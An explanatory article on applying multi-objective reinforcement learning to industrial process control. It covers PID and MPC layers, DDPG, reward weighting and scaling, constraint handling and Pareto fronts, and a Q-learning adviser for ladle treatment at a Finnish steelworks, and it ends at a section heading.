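# Reinforcement learning with several objectives in industrial process control

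## How plants are controlled today and what reinforcement learning adds

Industrial process control is the automatic regulation of temperatures, flows, pressures and compositions in plants such as furnaces, incinerators, boilers and distillation columns. These plants have several conflicting goals. According to *A Review of Model Predictive Control for the Municipal Solid Waste Incineration*, a hotter incinerator recovers more energy, but the heat can damage the equipment and raise harmful emissions. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a decision rule by trying actions, mostly in simulation, and scoring the results. Existing controllers already do many things well, and what reinforcement learning can add to a plant depends on what those things are.

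### The layers of control

At the bottom are the sensors, and the valves, dampers and motors that act on the process. Directly above them sit PID controllers, the standard feedback controllers of industry. A PID controller compares a measurement with its setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and adjusts a manipulated variable, which is a quantity it can change directly, such as a valve opening or an air flow. If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the output is

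u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

so the controller reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A PI controller omits the last term. Tuning means choosing the constants K. The loops usually run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, through which operators also act on the equipment.

A PID loop pairs one measurement with one manipulated variable. Model predictive control (MPC) handles several together. At each step it uses a model of the process to predict where the measurements will go under different sequences of moves, and it picks the sequence with the lowest cost, typically

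J = Σ w·(predicted error)² + Σ v·(change in manipulated variable)²

where w and v are weights and the moves must respect stated limits on valves, temperatures and so on. It carries out only the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Often the result goes to PID loops as their setpoints, so that MPC does the looking ahead and the PID loops do the fast correcting.

A slower layer chooses the setpoints from prices, demand and product targets. Operators supervise the whole system and can change a setpoint or switch a loop to manual control.

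Interlocks are separate from this hierarchy and do not optimise anything. An interlock is an independent protective function that shuts down or blocks equipment when a limit is crossed, regardless of the controllers' commands.

### A load of wet waste

Suppose a crane drops unusually wet waste into the hopper of an incinerator. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Application for Optimal Control* reports that waste first spends three to seven days in a pit to shed water. Its moisture still varies after that. On the drying grate, the surface water evaporates by 100 °C, but the water inside the waste keeps absorbing heat, so the waste ignites late. Less fuel is then burning in the same air, so furnace temperature and steam flow fall and the oxygen left in the flue gas rises.

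The PID loop for air flow makes no correction because the air flow is at its setpoint. The steam and oxygen loops do respond, but they can make things worse. A simple steam loop responds to low steam by speeding up the feeder, which pushes more wet waste onto the grate. A simple oxygen loop cuts the air when the drying waste would benefit from more.

An MPC controller with a model of these interactions could coordinate the moves. But if the plant has no moisture sensor, the wet load enters the calculation only as a gap between predicted and measured temperature. *Interval Type-II Fuzzy Broad Model Predictive Control* (2025), a design based on a plant in Beijing, subtracts the present prediction error from every later prediction. This treats the error as constant, although the wet load will eventually burn out.

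The setpoint layer might lower the steam target for a while. An operator watching the flame may do that sooner, and can also slow the grate or have the crane mix drier waste into the next load. If the temperature still falls below its limit, an interlock can block the feeder.

### Why some of the work stays manual

Most plants where people have tried reinforcement learning have the same difficulties as this example. Delay makes a PID controller that responds strongly overshoot, because it keeps adjusting before its earlier adjustments have taken effect. Engineers can weaken its response, but the plant then recovers more slowly. Changes in feedstock also cause problems. Constants tuned on dry waste work poorly on wet waste, and an MPC model fitted to last season's data gradually becomes less accurate.

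Coupling between variables forces designers to compromise. The Beijing design identifies five variables that strongly affect furnace temperature: primary air, secondary air, feeder speed, drying-grate speed and ammonia injection. Its controller adjusts only the secondary air and treats the other four as disturbances. This makes the problem tractable but leaves those four to be set separately.

Finally, some important quantities are not measured in real time. Dioxin concentrations, for instance, normally come from laboratory analysis. Models called soft sensors partly fill this gap by estimating such quantities from others that the plant does measure.

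MPC also struggles computationally with discrete decisions, uncertainty and highly nonlinear models, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025).

Atanasov and Ivanov, engineers at the Technical University of Sofia, call the conventional control of waste-to-energy plants "quite basic", so operators control them partly by hand. Manual control also has problems. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Application for Optimal Control* describes flame cameras obscured by glare and molten material, and distributed control system (DCS) alarms that go off falsely because they check only whether a reading has passed a fixed limit.

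### What reinforcement learning optimises

In reinforcement learning, the state s is the information about the plant at a given moment, such as temperatures, flows and oxygen. It often includes some recent history, because you cannot tell from current readings alone what is still on its way through the furnace. The action a is what the controller does next, such as setting a new air flow. The reward r is a number that scores the outcome. For several objectives, designers commonly use a weighted sum, multiplying each objective by a fixed weight and adding the results. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions.

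Training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the discounted return, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, define as the sum

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the run. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Its effect depends on how often the controller acts. With one decision every three minutes, a day is 480 steps, and γ = 0.99 shrinks a reward one day ahead to less than 1% of its face value. A controller that is supposed to save heat for tomorrow's prices needs a γ much closer to 1.

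A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With an accurate Q, a controller can accept a loss of steam now if drying the waste properly brings more steam later. (Process engineers often write the same mathematics with costs to minimise in place of rewards.)

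### One update of an actor-critic method

Lillicrap and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method. In a table of actor-critic work compiled by Bloor and colleagues, four of the seven applications use DDPG. In an actor-critic method, one neural network, the actor μ, chooses actions, and another, the critic Q, estimates their long-run value. DDPG also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, μ′ and Q′. One round of training goes as follows.

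1. The actor computes an action from the current state. The algorithm adds random noise to it, so that the learner tries things it would not otherwise try, and applies the result.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state s′ in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions. Consecutive measurements resemble one another, and random drawing weakens that correlation.
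4. For each transition it computes a target from the slow copies: y = r + γ·Q′(s′, μ′(s′)). This is the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows.
5. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))².
6. It adjusts the actor's weights. The slope of Q with respect to the action gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimated value, and the chain rule of calculus converts this into changes in the weights.
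7. It moves each slow copy a little towards its original: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, where θ stands for the weights and τ is much smaller than 1.

In an invented example, an air setting earns a reward of −2, the slow copies estimate the next state's value at −50, and γ is 0.99. The target is then −2 + 0.99 × (−50) = −51.5. If the critic had estimated −48, step 5 lowers that estimate, and later actor updates will tend to move away from the setting.

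Without the slow copies, the critic would be trained toward a target that shifts with each of its own updates. In the experiments by Lillicrap and colleagues, learning without them was very poor in many environments. Even with them, training is not guaranteed to converge when the networks are nonlinear. The experiments used simulated physics tasks and a driving game, where a bad action does no real damage. On a furnace, step 1 would move the air supply at random, which is the main reason developers train in simulators or from recorded plant data (offline reinforcement learning).

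### Four jobs for a learned policy

In advisory mode, a policy recommends settings and an operator decides whether to enter them. This is the easiest role to introduce into a running plant, but its benefit depends on whether operators follow the advice, and they may be reluctant to use settings that differ greatly from their usual practice.

Reinforcement learning can also choose setpoints in closed loop, without a person approving them, while conventional controllers carry them out. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case in the heating network of a research factory. Every 180 seconds, the policy decided whether two combined heat and power units and a boiler should run, at which of two temperature setpoints, and whether a heat store should charge or discharge. Local controllers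 still handled the pumps, valves and temperatures. If the buffer tank left its permitted temperature range, the old rule-based controller took over until the tank returned to that range. This fallback is triggered like an interlock, but it switches controllers instead of stopping the equipment.

In a 90-day simulation, the policy had a lower operating cost than the rules, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days on the real network, its cost was slightly higher, at 8.6 against 8.3 cents, and the temperature fell 3.5 kelvin short of the target, against 1.1 for the rules. The cost difference is inconclusive because the test was short and the starting conditions differed, but the larger temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance. The simulator's developers had calibrated it on plant data, and over two days it matched measured gas and electrical energy to within about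 6%, yet the policy's cost advantage in simulation did not appear in the real test. The policy also failed to exploit changing electricity prices in either setting, which Lademann and colleagues attribute to missing forecasts, the reward weights, delayed rewards, and a discount factor that gave the future too little weight.

A more modest use of reinforcement learning is to tune a PID controller. The policy adjusts the constants K, and the PID controller still computes every move. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by McClement and colleagues that trains a policy on a wide range of simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a PI controller on a process that was not in its training. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) goes further and builds the PID structure into the policy network.

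The last possibility is to let the policy move the valve directly, in place of the PID loop. Every error then reaches the equipment within one control step, and the policy has to stabilise the process itself. Gil and colleagues, whose work Bloor and colleagues survey, tried this outside simulation. They trained a DDPG policy to control acidity in open photobioreactors, which are vessels for growing algae. The policy first learned from records of a PID controller and was then adjusted daily on the real process. It tracked the setpoint better with less control effort.

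### Compared with model predictive control

The table summarizes the point-by-point comparison of the two approaches in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025).

| | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation while running | Solves an optimisation problem at every step; with nonlinear models the solution time often has no firm upper bound | Evaluates a trained network, quickly and in predictable time |
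| Computation beforehand | Little beyond fitting the model | Very many training samples, even for small problems |
| Model | Needed during operation, and usually in a smooth form that suits the optimiser | Not needed during operation; most training still uses a simulator |
| Limits | Written into the optimisation problem | Hard to enforce; policies tend to be too cautious or to break limits |
| Guarantees | Strong stability theory, valid as far as the model and its stated uncertainty are right | Little stability theory; safety guarantees mostly probabilistic |
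| New goals or equipment | Change the model, cost or limits | Usually retrain |

Speed matters less here than in robotics, because a furnace that responds over minutes leaves time for a large optimisation. In most cases, the choice between MPC and reinforcement learning depends on what models are available. Advocates' frequent claim that reinforcement learning needs no model is true of a policy in operation, but a plant too poorly understood for MPC is also hard to simulate, and a policy trained on a bad simulator inherits its errors. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage, since a training simulator can be slow and full of on/off logic that an MPC optimiser could not handle.

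Direct comparisons are consistent with this reading. In most of the studies Reiter and colleagues collected where the model was known, MPC did better than reinforcement learning. The difference in cost was less than 4% in two cases and 16% in a third. Reinforcement learning did better in some studies with poor models, but those studies did not include the robust forms of MPC designed for poor models.

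Reinforcement learning's more serious weakness is in keeping the plant within its limits. Bloor and colleagues note that process plants typically need every limit to hold at every step, during training as well as in operation. The standard framework for constrained reinforcement learning bounds only the expected total of violations, so a policy can satisfy that bound and still occasionally overheat a reactor. Stricter methods exist, such as safety filters that check or correct each action before it reaches the plant, but Bloor and colleagues judge that hard guarantees still need significant research.

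Their survey finds many successes in simulation but a persistent gap between simulation and industrial use, which they tentatively attribute to the amount of data the algorithms need. For processes that engineers understand well, they think reinforcement learning is best used to choose setpoints, with proven controllers underneath to keep the plant stable. For poorly understood processes, they consider learning control directly from plant data a strong option, although the shortage of safe data and the lack of hard guarantees are also most serious there.

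## How several objectives are combined for one learning controller

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, the return, but a plant with several goals produces several numbers at every step. Designers can add the objectives with weights, maximise one of them within limits on the others, or set thresholds for what is good enough. They can also train many policies, or one adjustable policy, and choose the compromise later. These methods can lead to different compromises even when everyone agrees on the goals.

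### Reward vectors and the Pareto front

With several objectives, the reward at each step becomes a vector, which is a list with one entry per objective. For an incinerator it might contain combustion efficiency and the negative of the nitrogen oxide concentration, so that higher is better in both entries. Discounting and adding the rewards separately for each objective gives every policy π a vector of expected returns:

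V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …, V_d(π))

Each policy π has a vector of values, with one entry Vᵢ(π) for each objective i. Two such vectors often have no natural order, because one policy can be better for efficiency and the other for emissions. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the standard definition of dominance, in which policy π dominates π′ if Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Choosing among them requires information about what people value, which Hayes and colleagues express as a utility function u that turns the vector into one number.

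Suppose a plant can run in three ways, and engineers score each for output and cleanliness on a scale from 0 to 1, higher being better:

- A: output 1, cleanliness 0
- B: output 0.4, cleanliness 0.4
- C: output 0, cleanliness 1

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. B is the only one that does not fail completely on any objective.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum replaces the reward vector with

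r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_d·r_d

where the weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. Its great convenience is that the result is an ordinary reward, so DDPG or any other standard algorithm can maximise it without modification.

In the example, let w be the weight on output and 1 − w the weight on cleanliness. A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.4 for any w. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so B never has the highest score. On a graph, B lies below the line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only find points on the outer edge of the set, called the convex hull. An engineer who slowly raised w would see the plant jump from C to A at w = 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

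Whether this matters depends on whether alternating between A and C is acceptable. A plant that ran each half the time would average 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than B. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between the utility of the average result, u(E[R]), and the average utility of the individual results, E[u(R)], where R is the vector of returns from one run. Suppose utility is the lower of the two scores. The alternating plant then has a utility of 0.5 by the first measure but 0 by the second, because each run scores 0 on one objective. B gets 0.4 by either measure. The average result is probably what matters for an annual fuel budget, while the individual run matters for a batch of product that a customer will accept or reject.

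### Why scaling matters as much as the weights

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its objective. With weights of 0.9 on output and 0.1 on cleanliness, A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.1. Recording cleanliness as a percentage raises C's score to 10, far above A's. Multiplying an objective by k has the same effect as multiplying its weight by k.

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a worked case from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem. The error cost was about 4,900 and the consumption cost about 400, so simply adding them did not work. The final reward was

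r = −(1.0·(error/10)² + 0.005·consumption + 0.005·fatigue)

where fatigue stands for wear. An error of 70 units now contributes 49 and a consumption of 400 contributes 2, a ratio of about 25 to 1, although the weights alone suggest 200 to 1. The ratio also changes as the process settles. At an error of 10 units the error term has shrunk to 1, half the consumption term. This fits the design's stated aim, which is to put the setpoint first and use the smaller costs as tie-breakers, but nobody could read it off the three weights.

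The size of a term is not the whole story either. A consumption cost that stays at 400 whatever the controller does has no influence on the choice of action. What matters is how much each term varies between the available options, so it is tempting to divide each objective by its spread in the current batch of training runs. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that this changes the weights. If objective i has weight wᵢ and spread sᵢ, the learner in effect uses

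w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / Σⱼ(wⱼ/sⱼ)

With equal weights and spreads of 0.2 and 0.05, for example, the effective weights are 0.2 and 0.8. These effective weights also drift during training, because the spreads depend on the current policy. When the spreads all differ, only weightings that put everything on one objective stay unchanged.

Rownak and colleagues divide each cost by a fixed reference value for the equipment, apply the weights, and then normalise only the total. Other researchers recommend normalising each objective separately, because otherwise the one that varies most has the most influence on learning. Rownak and colleagues accept that either order involves a trade-off. Normalising only the total keeps the relative weights fixed, which seems the better choice where they represent prices or a management decision.

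### An experiment with the weight on energy

Even with sensible scaling, the effect of a weight can be hard to predict. Schäfer, Seliger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Industrial Control*, trained a policy to hold the pitch angle of the Quanser Aero 2, a laboratory device with two motor-driven thrusters. The policy set one voltage between −24 and 24 volts, which went to one motor directly and to the other with its sign reversed. The reward was

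r = −(1 − α)·|Δ| − α·P

where Δ is the deviation from the target angle, P is the electrical power, and both are normalised. The experimenters began with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Performance changed sharply between the two lowest values, so they added 0.05 and 0.10. For each of the seven weights they trained five policies from different random starting points, for 500,000 steps each, and then ran one of the five on the real device without further training.

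One would expect a low α to give accurate but power-hungry control. Instead, the policies trained with α up to 0.25 overshot and kept oscillating, and their average results were not on the Pareto front. Some policy with a higher α was at least as good on both accuracy and power, and better on one. The results on the real device followed the same pattern. (The paper plots the results but does not tabulate them, and one policy per weight on the device gives no idea of the spread there.)

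This problem differs from the one with option B. At α = 0 the reward contains only tracking error, so the best policy for that reward must track at least as well as any other, but training failed to find it. Schäfer and colleagues suspect Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the size of each weight update. They think it may push the policy towards switching between extreme voltages, while the energy penalty discourages such swings and smooths the response. In preliminary runs the effect was weaker with plain stochastic gradient descent, which supports this explanation but does not confirm it.

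At the other end of the range, α = 1, the reward ignores the angle, so the ideal policy leaves the motors off. That policy is on the Pareto front because no policy uses less power, but it does not control the angle.

### One objective, with limits on the others

Plant engineers often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. They may not know how many tonnes of steam a milligram of nitrogen oxides is worth, but they know the permitted concentration. The constrained version of the problem is to maximise the main return J(π) while keeping C(π), the expected total of the quantity being limited, at or below a limit κ.

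The usual way to solve it is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on exceeding the limit. As Bloor and colleagues describe, training alternates between two steps. Written for rewards, they are:

1. Improve the policy on J(π) − λ·(C(π) − κ), with λ held fixed.
2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − κ)), where η is a small step size.

The algorithm raises the weight on the constrained quantity when that quantity is above its limit and lowers the weight when it is below. It thus searches for a weight that the engineer would otherwise have to guess.

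Now suppose the plant in the example must achieve a cleanliness of at least 0.4. The table shows each option's score under three ways of applying this requirement.

| Method | A | B | C | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude options below 0.4, then maximise output | excluded | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Lagrange multiplier: output + λ·(cleanliness − 0.4) | 1 − 0.4λ | 0.4 | 0.6λ | A if λ < 1, C if λ > 1 |
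| Penalty: output − β·(shortfall below 0.4) | 1 − 0.4β | 0.4 | 0 | B if β > 1.5 |

Applying the requirement directly selects B, which no weighted sum can do. The Lagrange multiplier method never selects B either, because for any fixed λ its score is a weighted sum. While A runs, cleanliness is too low and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the learner switches to C, cleanliness is higher than necessary, and λ falls again. The plant ends up running A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Its average cleanliness is exactly 0.4, which meets the requirement, but cleanliness is too low during the 60% of the time that A runs.

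A controller can meet a limit on average emissions even if emissions are briefly far above that limit. If a concentration stays at 40 for 23 hours and reaches 280 for one hour, the daily average is exactly 50. The controller has complied with an average limit of 50, even if the hour at 280 was dangerous or illegal. Discounting can make this worse because the standard formulation discounts the cost as well as the reward, so violations late in a run count for less.

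If each violation is penalised separately, with a term such as β·max(0, c − κ) at every step, hours within the limit can't offset violations. That is why the penalty in the table can select B. But Bloor and colleagues point out that a suitable β can be hard to find and that the penalty still doesn't guarantee strict compliance. Another option is to require that the process stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. With a decision every three minutes and δ = 0.01, this still permits almost five violations a day on average.

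Rownak and colleagues address another weakness of multipliers. If the training runs satisfy the limit for long enough, λ can shrink towards zero, and the penalty for violating the limit disappears. Their rule multiplies λ by a factor greater than 1 after any violation and by a factor slightly below 1 otherwise, while keeping it at or above a fixed floor. They prove that if the floor is high enough, which in the table means above 1.5, the best policy for the penalised problem also satisfies the limit. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this policy.

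Rownak and colleagues also show why good results in training are not enough. In operation, a policy usually runs without the random noise used in training. If the process is nonlinear, the noisy runs can satisfy a limit that the noise-free policy breaks. They bound the difference with a term that grows with the variance of the noise and the curvature of the process response. Engineers should therefore test the policy in exactly the form that will run.

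### Goals with thresholds

Thresholds can also be part of the way a controller compares actions. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, designers rank the objectives by priority and give each one except the last a threshold T. The controller then compares actions by the list

(min(Q₁, T₁), min(Q₂, T₂), …, Q_d)

one entry at a time, as a dictionary orders words. Anything above a threshold counts as equally good, so the next objective decides. With cleanliness first and a threshold of 0.4, A becomes (0, 1), B becomes (0.4, 0.4) and C becomes (0.4, 0). A loses on cleanliness, B and C tie, and B wins on output.

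*gTLO* (2022) combines thresholded lexicographic ordering with deep reinforcement learning in a single model that covers many preferences among the objectives. It reports promising results on a standard benchmark and on a manufacturing process.

Thresholds have two drawbacks. First, the ranking is sensitive to small errors. If the critic estimates B's cleanliness at 0.39 instead of 0.40, the rule selects C and output drops to zero. Second, a threshold on a total makes the right action depend on the past. Whether a boiler can run dirty for an hour this afternoon without exceeding its limit depends on what it emitted this morning. Hayes and colleagues show that with such a nonlinear utility, the usual split into reward so far and best future reward no longer works. Designers can partly work around this by adding running totals to the state, but this gives the policy more to learn.

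A related approach gives the policy a goal, such as a target concentration, and applies a penalty of 0 when the process is within a set tolerance of the goal and 1 otherwise. Bloor and colleagues note that almost every action early in training receives a penalty of 1, so the learner gets little information about which actions bring the process closer to the goal. Rewarding progress towards the goal helps but can lead to a poor policy.

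A fixed threshold has a similar problem. If it is too high, the learner never reaches it, and if it is too low, the learner has no reason to improve further. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning in process control* (Li, Gu and Song, 2023) proposes an algorithm that adapts its thresholds, selects which objective to pursue and adjusts the reward to match. In a simulated fermentation process, it did better than the other algorithms on most measures, and its set of solutions was closer to the true Pareto front. Fermentation suits such a test because its objectives conflict and the right preferences are hard to know in advance, but the result is weak evidence of how well the method would cope with a real plant's faulty sensors or changing raw materials.

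### Many policies, or one adjustable policy

The simplest way to get a set of policies is to repeat the training with different weights. This takes many training runs (Schäfer and colleagues needed 35 to cover seven weights), and it still misses options like B.

Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025), in *MORL4PC*, use evolutionary search instead. Each candidate is the complete set of weights of a neural-network policy. The algorithm works as follows:

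1. Run every candidate in a simulator and record its total for each objective separately.
2. Rank the candidates by Pareto dominance, using an established algorithm called NSGA-II, which also favours candidates in thinly populated parts of the front.
3. Combine and randomly alter the best candidates to produce new ones, and repeat.

Because no step adds the objectives together, a candidate like B can survive. Nothing dominates it.

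The test case was a simulated stirred-tank reactor that turns substance A into substance B. The policy observed the reactor temperature and the concentration of A, and set the temperature of the cooling water. The two objectives were the squared deviation of the concentration from its setpoint and a cost that combined a heating and cooling term with a charge for any emergency shutdown. Kotecha and colleagues then simulated fouling, a build-up of deposits that gradually reduces heat transfer. Switching between policies on the front gave a much smaller setpoint error than keeping one policy throughout, with little difference in cost.

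The experiment supports keeping several policies ready, at least in simulation. It also shows that designers can still have to choose some weights when they use a Pareto front. Here they had to decide in advance how heavily to weigh a shutdown against energy use, and because both are in the same objective, an operator cannot see the trade-off between them on the front.

A more compact alternative is to train one policy that takes the preference weights w as an input, written π(a | s, w) in *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026). In each round of training, the algorithm draws a random w, gives it to the policy along with the state, and uses w₁·r₁ + … + w_d·r_d as the reward. The network learns how the right action changes with the weights, so a person can later change its behaviour by changing w, without retraining. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied such a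 policy to simulated energy storage, where the objectives included the cost of electricity and the wear caused by charging.

Rownak and colleagues tested their method on a hybrid powertrain for heavy vehicles, with six objectives including fuel use, battery ageing and nitrogen oxide emissions. The battery had to finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. In a representative training run, the policy met this requirement for all 32 weightings of the objectives tested, on six driving cycles, some of which were not in the training data. Over ten runs, the method met the requirement for more weightings than a comparable method with a critic.

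A policy of this type has the same difficulty with B because it learns from weighted sums. In theory, using a weighted sum is not a limitation if policies may choose at random, because a random mixture of A and C beats B on average. But this again raises the question of whether averages are good enough.

### Who should set the weights, and when

An engineer usually guesses some weights, trains a policy, looks at what it does and tries again. MPC designers often tune their cost functions in much the same way. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the engineer stops at the first acceptable result and never sees the alternatives. Outcomes are also not proportional to the weights, so doubling the weight on power does not double the power. Hayes and colleagues cite a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study combined the two aims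 in one reward and got acceptable results, but a later study that tried several utility functions found better policies.

They also object that an engineer who chooses the weights is deciding how much pollution is worth how much output, a decision that belongs to the plant's management or to a public body. People can make that decision better when they see results in familiar units. A manager can discuss a policy that saves 3% of the fuel and raises nitrogen oxides by 5%, but not a weight of 0.8. Looking at a set of policies can also reveal that an objective is missing. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that keeps total pollution acceptable but concentrates it around a school, which would be a reason to add a separate objective for sensitive areas.

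Choosing the weights after training lets engineers adjust a controller to changing preferences. Dornheim and Link (2018), in *Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning for Reconfigurable Adaptive Optimal Control of Manufacturing Processes*, observe that the relative importance of objectives is often unknown when engineers design a controller and can change with production conditions. Choosing the weights after training also helps with simulator errors. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, trained one adjustable policy for a robot partly so that they could tune the weights after seeing how the robot behaved in reality.

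Computing a Pareto front is not always worthwhile. If all the objectives have market prices, a weighted sum with those prices is the right utility function, and one policy is enough until the prices change. An operator can read a front for two objectives off a chart, but a front for six is hard even to display. People also find it difficult to state their preferences, which is why, in a doctoral thesis, Lu (2025) developed a method for inferring the weights. Every additional policy also needs testing, and an adjustable policy is especially hard to test because good behaviour at 32 settings does not prove good behaviour at the settings in between.

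These considerations suggest treating the objectives in three ways. Legal and safety limits should not be handled as weights, because a large enough gain elsewhere could then always outweigh a violation. Prices can determine the weights for fuel and output. For trade-offs with no agreed price, such as wear against speed of response, operators could reasonably choose from a few tested policies.

It can be useful to adjust how far the controller may depart from normal practice. The European patent *EP 4235317 B1* (2026) describes a machine controller with an input that sets the relative weight of performance and staying close to a predefined control sequence. Operators could start close to that sequence and give performance more weight as they gained confidence in the controller.

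## Steelmaking: controlling the blast furnace, the converter and the ladle

An integrated steelworks makes liquid iron from ore in the blast furnace, burns most of the carbon out of it in the converter, and corrects the steel's composition and temperature in the ladle before casting. Small improvements can save a lot of energy. *Consistent Optimization of Blast Furnace Ironmaking Process* reports that steelmaking uses about 10% of the world's energy and that the blast furnace accounts for 65% of the energy used in making steel.

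### What happens in each vessel

A blast furnace runs continuously. Iron ore and coke, a fuel made from coal, go in at the top in layers, and hot air enters near the bottom. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which rises through the ore and removes its oxygen. Liquid iron, called hot metal, collects at the bottom with 4 to 5% carbon and a little silicon. Using less coke saves money and reduces carbon dioxide emissions, but coke also supplies the heat, and the iron and slag can solidify if the furnace gets too cold. Operators therefore keep some heat in reserve, which uses more fuel and raises the iron's silicon content. Their caution is reasonable given the cost of an unplanned shutdown, which *Hybrid fuzzy clustering and temporal deep learning framework for multi-parameter forecasting* puts at $700,000 to $1.2 million per hour.

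The converter works in batches, called heats. A lance blows oxygen onto the liquid iron for roughly a quarter of an hour, and the burning carbon and silicon heat the steel without any other fuel. It is hard to reach the right carbon content and the right temperature at the same moment. If the carbon is on target but the steel is too cold, more blowing heats it but also burns iron, which lowers the yield and leaves more oxygen in the steel. Steel that is too hot wears the brick lining. Phosphorus creates another conflict, because slag absorbs it better at lower temperatures, while casting needs hot steel.

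Operators make the final corrections to the steel's composition and temperature in the ladle. The SSAB steelworks in Raahe, Finland, uses CAS-OB (composition adjustment by sealed argon bubbling with oxygen blowing). Argon bubbles mix the steel, alloys correct its composition, and aluminium removes dissolved oxygen. Aluminium and blown oxygen together heat the steel, and scrap cools it. The order of these steps matters because reheating can burn alloying elements. Reheating should therefore come before alloying, but alloying then cools the steel again.

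| Vessel | What operators can adjust | What they can measure during the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blast furnace | Flow, temperature and oxygen content of the blast; coal injection; amount and layering of coke and ore | Gas composition, pressures and wall temperatures; the iron itself only when it flows out |
| Converter | Oxygen flow, lance height, stirring gas, lime and coolants | Off-gas, flame and sound; the steel itself only with occasional probes |
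| Ladle | Aluminium, oxygen, alloys and cooling scrap | Temperature, dissolved oxygen and composition, each from separate samples |

More sensors only partly help. The Japanese steelmaker JFE collects data from about 10,000 points on a single blast furnace (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Research Progress on Development and Application of Digital Blast Furnace Ironmaking Technology*), but operators cannot place a thermometer in the middle of the burning coke.

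### An adviser for ladle treatment

The ladle is the easiest of the three to turn into a reinforcement learning problem, because a heat involves only a handful of decisions. In *Steelmaking Process Optimised through a Decision Support System*, Andreiana, Acevedo Galicia and colleagues (2022) built a system that learned from the Raahe plant's records to advise its operators. Operators there choose many actions based on experience, and the system was meant mainly to help those with little experience.

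The developers described the steel by five quantities and cut each into ranges:

- Steel mass: below 110 tonnes, or above
- Dissolved oxygen: seven ranges, from under 1 to over 10 parts per million
- Temperature relative to the target: nine ranges, from more than 20 degrees too cold to at least 40 too hot
- Composition: correct, or wrong by one of four degrees
- Steel grade: four groups

This gives 2 × 7 × 9 × 5 × 4 = 2,520 states. The 28 actions are 15 amounts of aluminium for reheating, 11 amounts for removing oxygen, adding cooling scrap, and alloying. Operators or existing software calculate the quantities of oxygen, scrap and alloys. The learned part selects the next action and, for aluminium, the amount.

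The method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated return for each of the 70,560 combinations of state and action. Each recorded step updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1 and the maximum is over all the actions a′ in the next state s′. The term in brackets is the same kind of error that trains the critic in DDPG. With a table, however, there is no need for an actor, because the program can look up the action with the highest value.

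The reward ranks outcomes instead of adding weighted terms. A heat that ends with the wrong composition scores −100 whatever its temperature. If the composition is right, the reward is highest for a temperature on target and almost no dissolved oxygen, lower for a small miss, and negative for a large one. Each action also carries a small penalty, so that the learner finishes in few steps. Energy and emissions are not in the reward, so any saving has to come from fewer corrections and rejected heats.

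Q-learning needs a state before and after every action, but the plant's records lacked some of these states. In one heat, the steel cooled from 79 to 4 degrees above its target in 27 minutes. The log for that heat contains five measurements and eight additions, with several additions between the same two measurements. The developers estimated the missing states from the usual effect of each addition. They also marked the composition as correct after alloying, since operators rarely take another sample. Some of the values in the table therefore reflect what the engineers already believed about individual actions.

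Training replayed the recorded heats until no table entry changed by more than 0.001, which took 89 passes. This convergence shows only that the table has stopped changing, though Andreiana and colleagues treat it as validation of the algorithm. The maximum in the update includes actions no operator took in that state, which keep their initial values. If the table starts at zero and the usual action has a learned value of −30, an untried action looks 30 points better. This is a basic problem of offline reinforcement learning. Andreiana and colleagues expected the agent to discard combinations that make no physical sense, and they checked its recommendations against recorded heats before installing the system.

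### Two months at the Raahe plant

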